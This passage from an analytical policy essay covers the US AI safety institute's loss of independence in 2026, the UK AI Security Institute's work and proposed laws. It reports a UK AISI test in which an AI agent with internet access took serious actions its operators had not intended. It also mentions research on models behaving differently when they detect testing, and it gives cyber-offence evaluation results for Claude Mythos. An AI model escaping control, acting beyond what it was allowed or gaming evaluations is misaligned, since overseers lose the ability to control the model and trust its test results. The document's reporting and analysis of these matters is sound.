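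The institute continued to publish some work after the order, although by November the Associated Press was reporting that it had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST lists post-order items on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of a third, Kimi K3, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In the autumn the institute issued guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. It also released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users, with public comment open until February 2027. The pause may have had an exception for Chinese models, or officials may have approved these reports one at a time.

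The evidence for a narrower change is better. CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, according to reports Khanna cited, even though the AI Action Plan had asked for that research.

The latest pre-release evaluation of an American model on NIST's list is the December 2024 joint test of OpenAI's o1. The June directive therefore can't have ended a regular series of such reports, although it may have stopped some that CAISI was preparing. The public still gets reports, but they are mostly about Chinese models that anyone can download and test. CAISI's special advantage was its access to unreleased American models, and there is almost no recent published evidence of how it uses that access.

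### The White House moves closer

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out, so the reason for the resignation remains disputed. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November the institute still had no permanent director.

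On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When a reporter asked why the companies deserved this trust, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." By November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

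Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported. NIST had retitled its main AI page by the next day, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary. It is still a small sign of weak conceptual power, because the institute's job includes defining terms and it could not choose the ones in its own name.

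In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but both describe the White House gaining control. Because Lutnick had invited the two men, the White House did not have to take the institute from an unwilling department.

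### The case for security and coordination

The administration had good reasons to worry about publication. According to the Journal, officials feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could use a detailed public report to choose a model and find which safeguards to target. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. The NSA knows far more about real attacks than a small office at NIST, and had already lent specialists for the o1 test in 2024.

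Independent testing isn't much use if the findings never reach decision-makers. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to the people making AI policy. Some outsiders told the Associated Press that the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

These arguments support secrecy about dangerous details and a large role for the NSA. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules of a voluntary framework, removing pages about agreements or dropping findings on Chinese censorship. In 2024 the two institutes had published useful summaries while UK AISI withheld its biology results, so officials already had a way to protect sensitive findings without withholding everything else. Critics also fear that political staff could soften results to please the industry, which would be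 harder to detect the more the institute keeps private.

### Why friends in both parties were not enough

CAISI drew support from both parties and from industry, an unusual combination for a small office. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI around the time of the June order. Later that month the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, praising CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for American developers and asking them to let it publish where possible. In August Khanna, a Democratic representative, demanded explanations from Lutnick.

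The White House could ignore all of them without serious consequences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed Order 14409, Newsday reported, although it gave the leading role to other agencies. A developer could have refused to cooperate unless CAISI kept that role, but had little reason to. As in 2024, the companies needed a credible tester but not CAISI in particular, and the NSA is credible. They also had more important requests to make of the administration than protecting an office with a $10 million budget.

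The politicians asked for little or had little leverage. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the two bodies to work together. Khanna, who was in the House minority, could set a deadline for answers but couldn't force Lutnick to provide them. Khanna concentrated on Chinese propaganda, while Budd cared most about the research environment for American companies. Both wanted CAISI to publish more, but neither had an organised group of voters who would notice if it didn't.

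Carpenter's conditions for autonomy suggest why the White House could act so easily. On hacking, it could turn to the NSA instead of CAISI. CAISI may have been harder to replace on other subjects, such as measurement methods, but those were not what frightened the White House in 2026. The institute also had not openly fought for a policy that the administration opposed, so its supporters had no public cause to rally around. Like FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, it dealt mainly with disasters that had not happened yet.

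The institute's good name may still have helped it survive. In late June, just after the Journal's report, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the institute into law, so members of both parties evidently thought it worth keeping. But the White House wasn't trying to abolish it, so they never had to defend it against that.

### What a statute could change

The committee voted on H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, which Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues (2026) introduced on 18 June. The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, with voluntary testing agreements and no regulatory or enforcement power. The table compares events in 2026 with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee amended further before it voted.

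| Event in 2026 | What the bill would provide | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce replaced its chosen director within days | Commerce appoints a qualified director, with no protection from dismissal | Almost none |
| Officials paused public reports | The director "may" publish evaluations | Helps a director who wants to publish and can keep the job |
| Order 14409 gave NIST only a consulting role | The director joins any White House process on AI policy and can send findings directly to the National Security Council | A guaranteed hearing, but no veto |
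| Senior staff reportedly began answering to the White House | The centre belongs to NIST | Firmer grounds for Congress to object |

The centre's existence is the easiest thing for a statute to secure. Under the bill, a president could no longer abolish the centre by order, though this protection would end after five years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also let Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, which might help it compete with AI companies for staff.

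The institute's funding is less certain. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the Associated Press also gives a figure of $10 million a year. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. The British institute's budget is about eight times the current American one, so even $20 million a year would leave a wide gap.

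H.R. 9363 lets the director decide whether to publish and forbids publishing information from a company without its consent. A stronger law could require an unclassified summary of every major evaluation by a fixed date, with exceptions for security and trade secrets. Officials could still write a dull or misleading summary, but Congress would know when one was missing.

Protecting the director from dismissal is harder. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In May 2025, it let Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued. The 2020 decision left room to protect some lower officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. A centre director without regulatory power might qualify, but H.R. 9363 does not include such protection.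 Even if it did, the administration could choose a director for their lack of interest in testing, and the bill lets the Commerce Secretary judge who is qualified.

Another bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), would make NIST's director, or someone the director chooses, head of the centre. This would avoid long vacancies but tie the centre to another political appointee. The bill would also give staff and outsiders confidential ways to report violations of scientific integrity, which would help if officials tried to alter a finding. It authorises only $10 million, for 2027 alone, and would expire after six years.

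Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would certify private auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire these auditors to check their compliance with transparency rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would give CAISI more influence over companies because it would control who could inspect them, but it would not control whether they could release a model.

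Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the strongest powers but would give them to a new body, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. His bill would have the board set enforceable standards and require developers to give it access at least 45 days before releasing a model. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz said the bill gave the board and Commerce too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", and argued that federal standards should also deal with the patchwork of state AI laws. One objection is little evidence of how a full vote would go, and another Republican, Josh Hawley, endorsed mandatory testing the same day.

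H.R. 9363 has moved slowly despite unanimous support in committee. In early August, the bill-tracking site Modern Action still listed the June vote as the latest action. Separate bipartisan talks on AI safety in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised only that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

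## 2025 and 2026: the UK institute and the international network

### From safety to security

The British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name four months before the American one did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that UK AISI would become the AI Security Institute. It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle also said its work would not change.

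In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department already dealt with bias. He kept dangers that come from the models themselves, rather than from people misusing them, in the institute's remit and told it to test models from any country. The remit seems to have narrowed less than the announcement implied. In 2025 the institute published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions. According to The Star, its researchers were examining in 2026 whether models notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

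Kyle named the Home Office, the defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as partners, and the new name suited all three. Some observers suspected that he also had the United States in mind. Britain had refused that week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, and Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* presented the two decisions as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to a turn towards military and security uses of models that are vulnerable to attack. Ministers were also courting developers, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services the day the institute was renamed.

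In Carpenter's terms, the institute changed the basis of its claim to a moral reputation. It no longer claimed to protect people from unfair systems, and it strengthened its claim to protect them from criminals and attackers, which few politicians of any party would want to oppose.

### Staff, money and a new home

UK AISI has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the minister for AI. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also advises the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute also funds outside research through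 grants that it says total more than £15 million, which gives some academics a reason to want it to survive.

The institute's budget is less clear. The Star put its government backing at £360 million without saying how many years that covers. An Associated Press comparison with the American budget, carried by ABC News, implies about $80 million (roughly £60 million) a year. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools and hospitals. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives no separate figure for the institute.

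Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and split up the institute's parent department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. A prime minister who disliked the institute could have used the same reorganisation to sideline it.

### Six days to test Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that people could use it to find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. No law required Anthropic to give the institute access. The company had worked with the institute since 2024, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits the institute's recruits from Google DeepMind and other laboratories with winning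 developers' trust. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, whereas in 2024 the British and American institutes had reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded at this 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

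The second kind of test measures whether a model can sustain a long operation. Staff built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

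The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. CEPA's article credited the institute with a stronger finding, warning that Mythos could break into "previously secure critical infrastructure", though in April the model had failed the one test that resembled such infrastructure. Bertelli and Busuioc might have predicted this overstatement from a writer who admired the institute.

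Security experts cited the results widely, but it is hard to show that anyone acted because of them. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back. The institute urged organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs, but it is unclear how many did. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, according to the institute, the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Narayan also listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents. This funding is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because a summer of such incidents had also given ministers reason to worry.

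There is better evidence from 2025 than from 2024 that a developer acted on the institute's findings. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The published record of the 2024 tests contains nothing comparable. The GPT-5 tests are the closest the institute has come to gatekeeping power, though OpenAI could have released the model without the fixes.

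Developers' cooperation with the institute was still voluntary. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, the institute could not require it to. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that by 12 October the institute's scientists were testing "the latest generation" of models after work with developers and the US government, but it did not name the models.

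That summer, the institute had its own accident in a test where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. Narayan described it among cases of AI agents taking serious actions their operators had not intended. The institute stopped the related work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls. Losing control of a model is embarrassing for a body that advises others on control, but the institute's openness may have protected its reputation for following fair procedures.

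### The law that has not arrived

No act of Parliament establishes UK AISI or requires developers to give it access. Labour had promised binding rules before the 2024 election, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, and Kyle had spoken of a statutory code. In March 2025, Clark, a junior minister, still held out the prospect of legislation in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The King's Speech of May 2026 listed 37 bills but included no plan for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

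The summer's incidents reopened the question. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government began considering AI measures through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Later that month Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had tabled a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, this is the closest British ministers have come to proposing a legal right of access. However, the government would hold this right, and the institute could remain an office that a minister can close.

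In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's protections (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Less than three weeks later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that frontier models come mainly from the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to them if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). That position seems hard to reconcile with the clause Smith described, unless ministers want powers to investigate a dangerous system without a duty to test every new one. Ministers may also disagree with one another. In October Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to settle how far its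 rules should go.

### Why the British institute kept publishing

The British institute went on publishing while officials restrained the American one. The two bodies differ in several ways that might explain this.

| | UK AISI | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting head |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office | NIST, with senior staff reportedly answering to the White House |
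| Main security agency | The NCSC works alongside it | The NSA took the leading role |
| Published test of an unreleased American model in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None on NIST's list |
| Established by statute | No | No |

The UK institute's funding helps to explain how it could test Mythos so quickly. It is a much weaker explanation for why ministers allowed publication, since the American institute published work on Chinese models with an eighth of the budget.

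Cross-party support is no better an explanation. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute, which has since continued under two Labour prime ministers. But the American institute also had supporters in both parties, and they could not stop the White House from restraining it.

The attitude of the security agencies is a more promising explanation. The White House could give the NSA the leading role on hacking. In Britain, the NCSC has written publicly with the institute about cyber defence and advises it on securing its tests. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of. British security officials look more like the institute's partners than its replacement. But they could probably take over some of its work, so this protection depends partly on ministers not asking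 them to.

British ministers also had less to lose from publication. A report that a model is dangerous usually concerns an American company, and the ministers have had no public dispute with a leading developer comparable to the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But they still want investment from these companies.

The British institute moved closer to its head of government in the same year but did not fall silent, so closeness to political leaders cannot by itself account for the American silence. The difference was in what the leaders wanted. On 30 November Burnham had the institute publish its letter to him, in which it judged that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them and that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government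 trying to calm the public would have kept such a letter private, but Burnham wanted it published because he was calling for an agreement on AI at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

This makes agreement with ministers the best-supported explanation, and such agreement isn't evidence of autonomy. The institute has outlasted a change of party, a new name and the break-up of its department, which shows that quite different governments found it useful, but none of them wanted it silent. The institute would face a harder test if its directors publicly backed the committee of MPs against Reynolds, or published a damaging result about a company whose investment ministers were seeking.

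### Shared methods and the American retreat

Reputation might also give the institutes power abroad, if it leads other governments to test models in the same way. The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such bodies in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by February 2026 its name had changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

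That month the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software gives a model tasks and scores the results. Members had discussed the practices and questions in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

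Such choices of method can change a test's apparent result. In the Mythos simulations, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who stopped at ten million would have reported weaker performance. Mythos finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, so a tester who ran that simulation once would probably have recorded a failure.

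If ten governments used the same budgets, numbers of attempts and scoring rules, a developer that wanted them all to believe its results would have good reason to use them too. The network would then have conceptual power without giving anyone an order. The FDA's three phases of drug trials spread abroad in a similar way, although the FDA had a veto at home and most of the network's members do not.

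So far there is more evidence that other governments admire UK AISI than that they use its tests. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. Leung visited Australian leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year. But a government can copy the institute without using its tests. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside tester could set global standards. A Japanese-led G7 project and a United Nations scientific panel are also working on AI safety or standards.

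The United States stayed in the network. NIST noted in February that the agreed practices reflected much of the American institute's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests, so its staff were still shaping the common methods. NIST also said that the institute took part to "reflect American values" and would keep advocating US interests. Other governments have less reason to treat a method as neutral when a country that helped write it presents it as a national advantage. The halt in publication after June made the problem worse, because outsiders can learn little from unpublished tests.

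The UK and US institutes, at least, continued their technical cooperation after the halt, and in July they published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But Britain has taken over much of the public leadership. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. China belongs to the G20 but not to the network, so standards agreed there could reach further, although governments with such different interests may not agree on any.

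### A member with legal powers

The European Union takes part in the network through the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal authority that the British and American institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, a short time for a contested case, so any comparison still rests more on what the law permits than on how the Office has used its powers.

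The Mythos case shows that a good reputation can sometimes get a tester access that a statute does not. In April 2026 UK AISI had access to the model and the AI Office did not. This was partly because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules, and partly because the Act covers models placed on the European market, and Anthropic was holding Mythos back. By September the Commission had the advantage, because it could now demand access to a model on sale in Europe and fine a company that refused, while Britain had no way to compel Anthropic when it declined a test.

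Europe will also provide some evidence on Reynolds's warning. If developers start withholding their best models from a market of about 450 million people to avoid the Commission's powers, a smaller country acting alone would have good reason to expect the same. If they stay and comply, the warning will look weaker, though Britain would still have less bargaining power than the EU.
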